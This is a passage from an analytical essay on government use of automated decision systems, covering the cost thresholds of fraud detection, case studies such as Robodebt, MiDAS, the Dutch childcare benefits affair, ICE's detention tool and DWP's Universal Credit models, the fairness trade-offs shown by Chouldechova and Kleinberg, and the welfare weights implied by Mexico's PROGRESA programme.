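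The EITC raises a more basic difficulty because it is one of the transfers on which the argument depends. It is the largest cash-based safety-net programme in the United States, and the government administers it partly through audits. If the IRS withdraws the credit from an eligible family that did not answer a letter, it cancels the payment that was supposed to make efficient rules acceptable elsewhere. Elzayn and colleagues also cite evidence that audits can deter people from claiming support they qualify for. An agency that leaves redistribution to the tax system therefore has to count the transfers that its own system keeps from eligible people.

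## Control as an objective in fraud detection and enforcement

Governments audit people partly to raise money and partly to catch and deter those who break the rules. The second aim is a control objective, which means the agency wants to detect, deter or restrict people. Fraud units, police forces and immigration authorities all have control objectives, and often measure success by how many people they catch, penalise or detain. Control differs from efficiency because an agency may pursue it even at a loss.

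A fraud unit that recovers $5 for every dollar it spends serves both efficiency and control. If a unit spends $3 million to recover $1 million, it loses money, but an official with a control objective might still keep it open, believing that it deters other people or that cheats should face consequences whatever the price. Either can be a good reason. But deterrence is hard to measure, so an agency can use it to excuse almost any loss.

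Counting the people caught also hides mistakes. If an agency wrongly penalises someone who never appeals, it records a successful detection, much as the IRS counts an unanswered letter as a productive audit. Agencies have much more reason to estimate how much fraud they missed than how many honest people they accused, because ministers and journalists ask about the missed fraud.

### How the cost of a mistake sets the threshold

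An agency that acts on predictions must decide how likely fraud has to be before it investigates. The standard rule in decision theory depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, C(FP) the cost of a false positive (investigating an honest claimant), and C(FN) the cost of a false negative (failing to stop a fraud). Correct decisions are assumed to have no cost.

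If the agency investigates, it makes a mistake only when the claim is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(FP). If it leaves the claim alone, its expected cost is *p* × C(FN). It should therefore investigate when

(1 − *p*) × C(FP) < *p* × C(FN)

which rearranges to

*p* > C(FP) ÷ (C(FP) + C(FN))

Suppose a missed fraud costs $2,000, and the agency counts only $100 of staff time for a wrongful investigation. Investigating then has the lower expected cost when the probability of fraud is above 100 ÷ 2,100, or about 5 per cent. If a wrongful investigation also does $3,000 of harm to an honest claimant, who falls behind on rent while the agency withholds payment, counting that harm raises the threshold to 3,100 ÷ 5,100, or about 61 per cent.

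Imagine 1,000 claims that each have a 10 per cent chance of being fraudulent. An agency that counts only staff time as a cost will investigate them all, because doing so prevents $200,000 of fraud and wastes $90,000 on the 900 honest claimants. Its calculation leaves out the $2.7 million of harm that those 900 people suffer. The result would be the same even if the model's probabilities were perfectly accurate.

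The formula simplifies by counting staff time as a cost only in mistaken investigations, but counting it in every investigation barely changes the thresholds, to 5 and 62 per cent. It also assumes that an investigation always stops the fraud. More importantly, the harm is not fixed. If the agency kept paying people while it checked and the harm fell to $200, the threshold would drop to 13 per cent, so the agency could justify checking many more claims.

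An agency also needs much stronger evidence to punish people than to review their claims. A 10 per cent chance of fraud may justify a phone call, but it cannot justify a fine. In Australia and Michigan, the authorities built systems that imposed debts on the basis of suspicion, with little or no investigation.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. The government wanted to recover overpayments of benefits and had already counted the savings in its budget. The benefits agency divided a person's annual earnings from tax records by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, the agency asked for an explanation, and it raised a debt if it received none or rejected the one given.

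Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual earnings are A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she gets a bill for A$5,850 although she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but they are the least likely to have claimed benefits for part of it.

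Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old. A wrong notice therefore had little consequence for the agency, and when C(FP) is close to zero, so is the threshold for sending a notice. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, argues that individuals should not carry the burden of recognising and challenging faulty government systems, a burden that Robodebt placed almost entirely on them.

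Australia's Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully raised about A$1.76 billion of debts against some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, judged the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and heard evidence about welfare recipients who took their own lives after getting debt notices. By the commission's figures, the scheme cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

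Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with harsher penalties. In October 2013 it launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find and penalise fraud. MiDAS also used fixed rules, in this case to detect conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. One rule spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so someone who had worked for a month and then claimed benefits could appear to have been working while claiming.

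MiDAS sent these people a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If they did not reply within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud, even though fraud requires intent and an unread message is not evidence of it. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and some faced demands of up to $100,000.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from those two years and concluded in 2017 that 85 per cent of the roughly 40,000 findings MiDAS had made alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had taken some part. The agency refunded about $21 million, and the state later settled a class action for another $20 million. Michigan now uses AI to help process applications for food aid. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) describes unease about the state's earlier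 automation failures, though a state spokesperson said all applications are subject to review.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Machine learning did play a part in the Netherlands, where the tax administration pays parents a benefit towards childcare costs. In 2013 Dutch media revealed that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits fraudulently. Politicians demanded tougher control, and the tax administration pursued it in several ways at once.

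The Dutch tax administration used a risk classification model that learned from past cases and picked applications for officials to check. One of its risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

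In another method, which relied on human judgement, investigators who suspected a childcare agency of fraud also treated the parents who used it as suspects. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 on 232 families whose payments officials had stopped in one such case. Investigators assumed that 80 per cent of the parents in these groups were cheating and the other 20 per cent were innocent. Even if that guess had been right, the threshold rule would justify stopping everyone's payments only if harming an innocent family was less than four times as bad as missing a guilty one. The harm to an innocent family could easily be greater than that, because a family that loses its childcare money may also lose the job that depended on it.

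The heaviest losses came from a rule that made families repay the whole benefit if they could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs. For example, a family might have received €12,000 towards a bill of €13,000 but been unable to prove that it had paid €300 of its €1,000 share. A proportionate correction would have been about €277, but the tax administration would have demanded all €12,000. Parents on low incomes, who were least able to repay, owed the most because they had received larger benefits.

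A parliamentary committee published its findings in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000. Separately, a Dutch court had stopped SyRI, a system that linked government databases to look for fraud. Amsterdam later tested a welfare model called Smart Check and abandoned it.

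### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

Control can also be an objective where there is no money to recover, as in US immigration enforcement. In 2013 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide. It scored each person ICE arrested on the danger they posed and how likely they were to abscond, then recommended detention or release, or left the choice to a supervisor. The tool used a points system written by people rather than learned from data.

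The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2015 that the tool took a lot of staff time and was not effective in determining whom to release. According to a 2018 Reuters report, ICE changed the tool in 2017 so that it could no longer recommend release, even for people it scored as low risk.

In the formula, this sets the threshold for detention at zero, because the recommendation no longer depends on the risk. That is correct only if detaining someone who poses no danger does no harm. ICE records obtained by civil liberties lawyers show that before June 2017 its New York office released about 47 per cent of the people whom the tool scored as low risk, and afterwards about 3 per cent. In 2020 a federal judge found that the office had probably adopted an unlawful policy of refusing release, and ordered it to stop.

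The software change was probably not the only cause. Officers could always override the recommendation, and they were working for an administration that wanted more detention. The tool's designers had included an option that protected people from unnecessary detention, and ICE could remove it by changing the settings.

### The UK Department for Work and Pensions in 2026

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Britain's benefits system and spends more than £300 billion a year on benefits and pensions. It aims to reduce overpayments from fraud and error to 2.8 per cent of spending by 2028-29. It has also committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion, before subtracting the cost of achieving them, from work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030-31. The minister Lilian Greenwood confirmed this commitment in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), an answer to an MP's question.

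These targets leave out people who get too little. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), DWP overpaid an estimated £9.9 billion in 2025-26 and attributed £6.8 billion of this to fraud, a category that requires only a suspicion of intent. Officials' mistakes also caused £1.2 billion of underpayments, and claimants missed another £3.7 billion because of errors in their own claims. DWP publishes the £3.7 billion separately from its fraud and error statistics because claimants are not legally entitled to the extra money until they report the relevant facts. But a model designed to detect only overpayments will not identify these claimants. The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending, wants DWP to take its own errors as seriously as those of claimants, according to Civil Service World's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error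 crackdown*.

DWP's main machine learning model assesses requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official DWP transparency record, describes the model as a classifier that scores each request for fraud risk before payment. An official reviews the high-risk requests and decides whether to pay them.

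DWP tested the model for fairness on requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and published the results in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). It found the model 2.9 times as effective as random sampling at identifying fraudulent requests. DWP did not publish what share of referrals were correct, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. It paid out £0.8 billion in advances that year and estimates that between zero and £60 million of this was fraud or error. At the top of that range, 7.5 per cent of the money was wrongly paid. If the same share of requests were fraudulent, about 22 per cent of the model's referrals would be correct, and the other people it flagged would be honest. If there was less fraud, the proportion of honest people would be higher.

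That could still be a sensible threshold. The average advance is about £570, and on these assumptions the threshold rule would justify the model's referrals only if a wrong referral costs less than about £160. DWP found that the median wait was one day longer for people whose requests officials approved after a referral than for others. A day's delay may well cost most of them less than £160, but the median does not show how long the longest waits were.

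A false positive probably did more harm when the model was new. The BBC's *Universal Credit* reported that officials then put flagged payments on hold until they had dealt with the referral, and advances are for people in urgent need. DWP later stopped routinely suspending flagged claims. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reported that Neil Couling, a senior official, told MPs this followed "feedback from claimants and elected representatives". DWP could therefore reduce the harm of a false positive without making the model more accurate.

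The model's financial benefit is modest. Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, told MPs in December 2025 that it had directly prevented less than £5 million of fraud in three years, by flagging about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). He credited wider improvements in control with preventing much more. He also said that DWP had no formal programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. DWP therefore lacks the kind of evidence that random audits give the IRS. It has not disclosed what the model costs (Civil Service World, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*), so nobody outside the department can tell whether the model pays for itself.

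The fairness results are more troubling than DWP's summary suggests. The department compared how often the model flagged each group and how often officials then refused the advance, counting each refusal as a correct referral. A ratio of 1 means the group had the same rate as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
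| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 is less alarming than it looks, because people over 65 made up only 0.1 per cent of the sample and can claim Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are harder to dismiss. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags were much less likely to be correct.

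DWP noted that referrals were about as likely to be correct for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. Non-UK nationals were still more likely to be wrongly flagged, because the model flagged their requests at a higher rate. If it flagged 100 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals, and 20 of those flags were right, it would flag 227 of every 10,000 requests from non-UK nationals, and about 44 of those would be right. About 183 requests from non-UK nationals would therefore be wrongly flagged, compared with 80 from UK nationals.

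DWP regards a result as "good" when both ratios point in the same direction, and by that test the model works well for couples. With the same invented starting figures, it would wrongly flag 79 couples and 80 single claimants for checks per 10,000 requests, but it would find only 4 fraudulent requests from couples, compared with 20 from single people. The test does not reflect this difference because it depends only on whether each ratio is above or below 1.

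DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model in use, but promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could examine, because too few of the people flagged had answered its questions about ethnicity, disability and other characteristics.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the model after hearing concerns about nationality. It closed the matter in August 2026, after classified material from DWP satisfied it that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). This is reassuring about the inputs, but a model can still flag non-UK nationals more often through other information, and DWP's own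 figures show that this one did.

DWP is testing a second use of AI, to choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews. These reviews check whether a claimant is getting the right amount, and can uncover underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported the trial in November, along with the department's assurance that staff will make all decisions.

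The month before, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. Greenwood replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. That can be true even if AI selects claims for case review, because a review is officially a check on accuracy and a member of staff decides whether to take it further. But a claimant selected this way could still end up in a fraud investigation, and Greenwood gave no figures on which claimants that might affect.

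There is a strong case for selecting claims for review more accurately. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) estimates that case reviews saved £581 million over three years, more than DWP had expected. In 2024-25, however, only 20 per cent of the claims that staff reviewed were incorrect. DWP had originally assumed about 30 per cent, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's guide *DWP's Targeted Case Review*. Four in five reviews therefore burdened someone whose claim was correct, and a more accurate model could spare many of these people.

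The harm a needless review causes depends on the person. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a woman describes the effect of repeated reviews by the DWP, which knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. This single account doesn't establish how common such harm is or that AI selected her for review. It suggests that a single average estimate of the harm from a false positive would be far too low for some claimants.

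### How far the defence of fraud control holds

Defenders of fraud control can argue that money paid to people who lie is not available to people in need, and that voters may stop supporting a benefit they believe is easy to cheat. DWP's counter-fraud work saved an estimated £4.5 billion between April 2022 and March 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The Dutch government was also reacting to real fraud in 2013.

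This justifies having a control objective, but not every way of pursuing one. Robodebt and MiDAS took large sums from people who did not owe them, and both governments had to pay money back, so neither system usefully protected public funds. In the Netherlands, the attempt to protect confidence in the benefits system ended with the government falling. ICE's tool protects no fund, and its best justification is that detention protects the public from dangerous people and ensures that others attend court. That would support detaining people with high scores, but not the low-risk people whom the New York office had previously released.

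A better argument is that officials are biased too. Without a model, Dutch investigators treated hundreds of parents as suspects because of the childcare agency they used. In Michigan, even when staff took part in fraud findings, 44 per cent of those findings were wrong. The argument is strongest for DWP, which does not tell its reviewers whether a referral came from the model and mixes in low-risk cases so that they do not assume guilt. But DWP has not published comparable figures for the age and nationality of the people staff would pick without the model, so the claim that the model is fairer than staff is untested.

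The comparison with human bias gives less support to the other systems. MiDAS was wrong nearly twice as often when it ran without staff, although the cases that staff handled may have differed in other ways. Before Robodebt, Australian officials usually asked employers for pay records before raising a debt, and the scheme saved money by skipping that step. ICE's change removed a recommendation that could have restrained officers who were too ready to detain people.

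A fairer risk model alone would not have prevented the Dutch benefits affair, because reclaiming the whole benefit would have ruined families however the agency selected them. Harsh laws or bad management may have caused the harm, and a system with a different objective might have done just as much. Dutch officials believed that the law required them to reclaim the full amount, and the country's highest administrative court agreed for years, until it ruled in October 2019 that they could reclaim less. The severity was therefore partly a matter of interpretation, and the officials had been free to argue for a milder one.

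Michigan's law was also harsh in setting a fourfold penalty, but it reserved that penalty for people who had deliberately deceived the agency. MiDAS imposed it on people who had missed a message. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 American court cases about disability, unemployment and food benefits and found similar failures. She traced departures from the law to the point where agencies translated legal requirements into computer logic, so the statute itself may be reasonable in such cases.

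Robodebt is the clearest case of bad management. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful without new legislation, but officials went ahead. A more recent British example also looks at first like a management failure. The tax authority, HMRC, wrongly stopped child benefit for 23,000 families because faulty data suggested they had emigrated. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact* (2026) reports the National Audit Office's finding that HMRC had dropped a check against payroll records, partly because it lacked experienced staff. That check could have shown that many parents were still working in Britain.

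The objective contributed to the failure along with management, because it affects which safeguards managers think they can drop. Asking employers for pay records and checking a payroll database both protect people from false positives, but they look like nothing but costs to a manager who has to deliver savings and does not have to count wrongful accusations. If HMRC had counted the harm to those families, the payroll check would have been one of the last things to cut.

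The ICE case is the hardest to explain with this defence. Congress had not changed the law on who could be released, and the tool was still scoring people as low risk. The main change was in what the administration wanted from the system, and within months the New York office had almost entirely stopped releasing these people.

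## Equity between groups and priority for people in need

Equity can require an agency to treat people alike, to treat them differently, to reach different groups at the same rate or to put the worst-off first, and these requirements often lead to different decisions about the same people. When ICE's New York office stopped releasing low-risk people, for example, its treatment of the people it arrested was hardly fairer, even though it treated them more alike.

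### Four ways to share a hundred places

Suppose 1,000 people apply for supported housing in a city that has 100 places. Each belongs to one of two ethnic groups, A or B. Staff have assessed every applicant as high-need or low-need, and we assume for now that the assessments are correct.

| | High need | Low need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Group B | 40 | 660 | 700 |

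Equal treatment of like cases means that people who are the same in the relevant respects get the same treatment. If eligibility is all that matters, the 1,000 applicants are alike, and the city should hold a lottery that gives each of them a 10 per cent chance.

Treating unlike cases fairly means giving suitably different treatment to people who differ in a relevant respect. The city might decide that high need should make a person nine times as likely to get a place. A weighted lottery would then give each high-need applicant a 50 per cent chance and each low-need applicant about 5.6 per cent.

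Parity between groups means that groups receive a benefit, or bear a burden, at the same rate. Under parity, the city would house 10 per cent of each group, or 30 people from A and 70 from B. If it started with the neediest people in each group, all 30 of A's places would go to high-need applicants, while B's 70 would go to its 40 high-need applicants and 30 others.

Priority for the worst-off means helping the people in greatest need first, whichever group they belong to. Under this rule, the city would house all 100 high-need applicants.

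| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | High-need people housed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30 | 70 | 10 |
| Weighted lottery | 43 | 57 | 50 |
| Parity between groups | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Worst-off first | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The lottery figures are averages. The plain lottery and the parity rule give each group the same number of places, so a report that only counted places by group would not show the difference between them. The parity rule also treats applicants with the same need differently, since a high-need applicant is certain of a place in group B but has only an even chance in group A.

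A supporter of parity could reply that records of need are often wrong, like those of the disabled claimants whom reviewers never checked. Suppose staff have filed another 40 high-need people in group B as low-need. Putting the worst-off first would miss all 40. Parity would reach only about two of them, because the 30 extra places for B would go to people chosen from 660 files that look alike, and 30 high-need people in group A would lose their places. The gap between groups is a good reason to check the assessments, and the city would do better to reassess group B than to close the gap without correcting them.

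### Measuring parity in a predictive model

An agency that uses a model can look for parity in the model's decisions or in its mistakes. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines four measures now in common use.

| Measure | What must be equal between groups |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of people the model flags |
| Predictive parity | The share of flagged people who have the predicted characteristic |
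| Error rate balance | The false positive rate and the false negative rate |
| Calibration | The share of people with the characteristic at each score |

Chouldechova's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as White people. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both were right about the facts. COMPAS had predictive parity, Northpointe's standard, at the usual cut-offs, but lacked the error rate balance that ProPublica was asking for.

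In these terms, the DWP tested its advances model for statistical parity and predictive parity but not for error rate balance, the measure on which non-UK nationals fared clearly worse than UK nationals.

### Why the measures conflict

COMPAS's developers could not have satisfied both sides by building a better formula, unless it predicted perfectly. Chouldechova shows this with an identity that holds for every group and every yes-or-no prediction. It uses four quantities:

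- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that has the predicted characteristic.
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of flagged people who have it.
- FNR, the false negative rate or miss rate, is the share of people with the characteristic whom the model does not flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the characteristic whom the model flags.

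In a group of *N* people, *pN* have the characteristic, and the model correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* people do not have it, and the model wrongly flags (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR of them. By the definition of precision, wrong flags stand to correct flags as 1 − PPV stands to PPV. Therefore

(1 − *p*)*N* × FPR = *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

and dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*N* gives

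FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, the last two factors are equal for both. The first factor is larger for the group with the higher base rate, so that group must have the higher false positive rate. The only exceptions are a model whose flags are never wrong and a model that finds nobody.

Suppose a benefit agency's model has a precision of 60 per cent and a miss rate of 40 per cent in each of two groups of 1,000 claims. Thirty per cent of claims are wrong in one group and 10 per cent in the other.

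| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 180 | 60 |
| Correct claims | 700 | 900 |
| Correct claims flagged | 120 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 17.1% | 4.4% |

An honest claimant in the first group is nearly four times as likely to face a needless check. The agency could lower that group's false positive rate to 4.4 per cent, but only by changing the model's precision or miss rate for the group. If the miss rate stayed at 40 per cent, precision would have to rise to 85 per cent, and a flag would then be stronger evidence of a wrong claim in the first group than in the second. If precision stayed at 60 per cent, the model would have to miss 84 per cent of the first group's wrong claims.

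Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. Their first condition is calibration, in a stricter form than Chouldechova's. In each group, for example, 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 must have the characteristic. They add two balance conditions. People who have the characteristic must receive the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do not.

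The proof is short. Let *y* be the average score of people with the characteristic and *x* the average score of people without it. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so

*py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which gives *x* = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation can hold for both groups only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction. All three conditions can therefore hold together only with perfect prediction or equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only if the data come close to one of these two cases. The result applies to a panel of human experts as well as to software.

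Researchers have to measure case by case how large the gaps must be in a given system and how much accuracy an agency would lose by narrowing them, because neither proof shows this. The proofs also take the base rates as given. In Broward County the recorded reoffending rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants. Such figures usually count new arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol. If policing explains part of the difference, then part of the conflict is due to how reoffending is recorded, and the scores of a model that looks calibrated match arrest rates, which may differ from actual reoffending rates.

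An agency therefore has to choose which measure matters most, and a sensible choice depends on what happens to the people it flags. If they face an investigation or a penalty, the false positive rate matters most, because innocent people are harmed when they are wrongly flagged. If they receive help, the miss rate matters more, because people whom the model misses go without it. Calibration matters wherever officials read the scores, because officials have a reason to treat people with the same score differently if it means different things for different groups. Statistical parity suits fewer cases. Chouldechova considers it reasonable for hiring and admissions, where the law sometimes requires it, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

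### Welfare weights and the social welfare function

Parity measures compare groups with each other but do not show how well anyone is doing. The city could achieve perfect parity by leaving all 100 places empty. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) criticize much of the research on fair algorithms because it can make benefits equal but cannot express their total size.

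Economists bring the two together in a social welfare function, a formula that scores a policy by its effects on everybody. A common version is

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ is the first person's wellbeing under the policy, *w*₁ is that person's welfare weight, and so on for all *n* people. If every weight is 1, *W* is total wellbeing, which is the utilitarian standard.

Other versions give priority to people who are worse off without assigning weights to named groups. Siegel, in *Fairness, Efficiency, and Feature-Awareness in the Allocation of Public Goods*, describes two well-known examples. The Nash function, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's levels of wellbeing together instead of adding them. The maximin function, which Siegel attributes to the philosopher John Rawls, is based only on the wellbeing of the person who is worst off. Suppose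 an agency must choose one of three programmes for two households.

| Programme | Household 1 | Household 2 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 100 | **120** | 2,000 | 20 |
| Y | 40 | 60 | 100 | **2,400** | 40 |
| Z | 45 | 45 | 90 | 2,025 | **45** |

A utilitarian would choose X, a follower of Nash would choose Y, and a follower of maximin would choose Z. The three standards belong to one family of functions, which add up *u*^(1−ξ) ÷ (1 − ξ) for everyone affected. The number ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets how strongly the function favours the worse-off. When ξ is 0, the function gives the utilitarian sum. When ξ is 1, it uses logarithms instead and ranks policies as the Nash product does. As ξ grows without limit, the function approaches maximin. In this example, Y still ranks highest when ξ is 5, but Z does when ξ is 6.

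These functions also contain welfare weights, though nobody has to write them down. Under the Nash function, a small gain counts in inverse proportion to the person's present wellbeing, so one unit for someone at 20 is worth five units for someone at 100. Under maximin, everyone except the worst-off has a weight of zero. An agency that chooses Z over Y under this rule takes 15 units from one household to give 5 to the other. It would still choose Z if the loss were larger, as long as the household that lost did not become the worse-off of the two.

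### The weights implied by a Mexican cash programme

An agency may give a group priority because its members gain more from the help, or because the agency gives their gains more weight. Either reason can produce the same list of recipients. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) presents a method for separating the two reasons and applies it to PROGRESA, a programme the Mexican government launched in 1997. PROGRESA paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if they went to the doctor or sent their children to school. It ranked households by a poverty score calculated statistically from facts such as income, occupation, housing materials and indigenous language.

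The government introduced PROGRESA in stages, which allowed a large experiment. Of 506 villages, 320 chosen at random joined in 1998, while the other 186 had to wait until 2000. By comparing the two sets of villages, researchers can estimate how much different kinds of household gained. Björkegren and colleagues did this for consumption, children's sick days and missed school days. They then searched for the values that would best explain how the score had ranked 7,767 households. In their model, the value of paying household *i* is

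Δ*S*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ × (*b*₁Δ*v*ᵢ₁ + *b*₂Δ*v*ᵢ₂ + *b*₃Δ*v*ᵢ₃ + *a*)

The weight *w*ᵢ depends on the household's characteristics. Each Δ*v* is the household's gain in one of the three outcomes, each *b* is the importance of that outcome, and *a* is the value of making the payment regardless of what it achieves. If the programme gives two households the same rank when one would gain three units of benefit and the other would gain two, the first household's weight must be two-thirds of the second's.

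PROGRESA ranked indigenous households far above others with similar income, size and education, but the implied weight on indigenous households was lower. Indigenous households gained much more consumption from the payments. Their advantage in the ranking was 0.606 on the study's logarithmic scale, whereas it would have been 1.987 if the programme had given every household the same weight and still valued outcomes in the same way. The estimated difference in weight is −0.174 in logarithms, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.225 to −0.042. The researchers describe this as 17.4 per cent lower, although the exact conversion is about 16 per cent. The implied weights favoured poorer, larger and less educated households, and a statistical test firmly rejected equal weights for all.

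The result for indigenous households is less secure because it depends on the method. The main estimate uses the logarithm of consumption, so a 10 per cent rise counts equally for a poor household and a richer one. When the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead, the weight on indigenous households became positive. It was also positive, though barely distinguishable from zero, when they used only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking. The safer conclusion, which holds in both alternative estimates, is that the programme favoured indigenous households less than its ranking suggested. The researchers' summary for a general audience, VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), is similarly cautious, reporting no implicit favouritism and "some evidence" of slight disfavour.

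The method also needs at least one characteristic that affects how much households gain but policymakers would not value for its own sake. The study used details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If officials did care about those details, or about a kind of hardship the survey did not record, their concern for needy people could appear in the results as a high value on consumption. The sample covered only poor villages and families with young children. The weights fit the ranking but may not match what officials intended, since officials could not know in 1997 who would gain most. When the government revised the score in 2003, the implied weight on indigenous households became slightly positive, at 0.062.

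VoxDev suggests that campaigners could use such "value audits" to challenge a proposed policy before it takes effect. This is not yet practical for most government AI, because few agencies have tested how their decisions affect different people. The IRS's random audits, for example, show which taxpayers owe money, but not how much of a burden an audit is for each of them.

### Whether welfare weights are arbitrary

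Critics can object that no fact determines whether a poor person's dollar should count as 1.25 treasury dollars or 3. An official could therefore choose the weight after seeing the list it produces. They can argue that it is more honest to count everyone equally and leave value judgements out.

Equal weights are also a value judgement. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that even a developer who only maximises accuracy is using a social welfare function. In that function, each person's benefit is a correct prediction, and all correct predictions count the same. A fraud model built this way gives false accusations and missed frauds equal weight, which few people would defend as an explicit policy.

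"Equal" can also mean more than one rule. An agency can count dollars equally or count wellbeing equally, and the two rules differ if an extra dollar adds more to the wellbeing of people who have less. Suppose wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption in economics. An extra $100 then adds about five times as much to the wellbeing of someone who earns $10,000 as to that of someone who earns $50,000. An agency that gives both people's wellbeing equal weight therefore has to give a dollar for the poorer person about five times the weight of a dollar for the richer one.

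This reply shows that agencies cannot avoid weights, but not which weights are right or who should set them. Agencies often don't need an exact figure. For the thousand claims, someone who favours a weight of 1.5 and someone who favours 3 can agree to review disabled claimants first, because both weights are above the tipping point of 1.25. If the agency publishes the weight at which its decision would change, officials will also find it harder to hide that they picked a weight to suit the result. Weights based on need are easier to defend in this way than weights based on ethnicity, which anti-discrimination law may forbid.

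### Ranking and weighting when places are scarce

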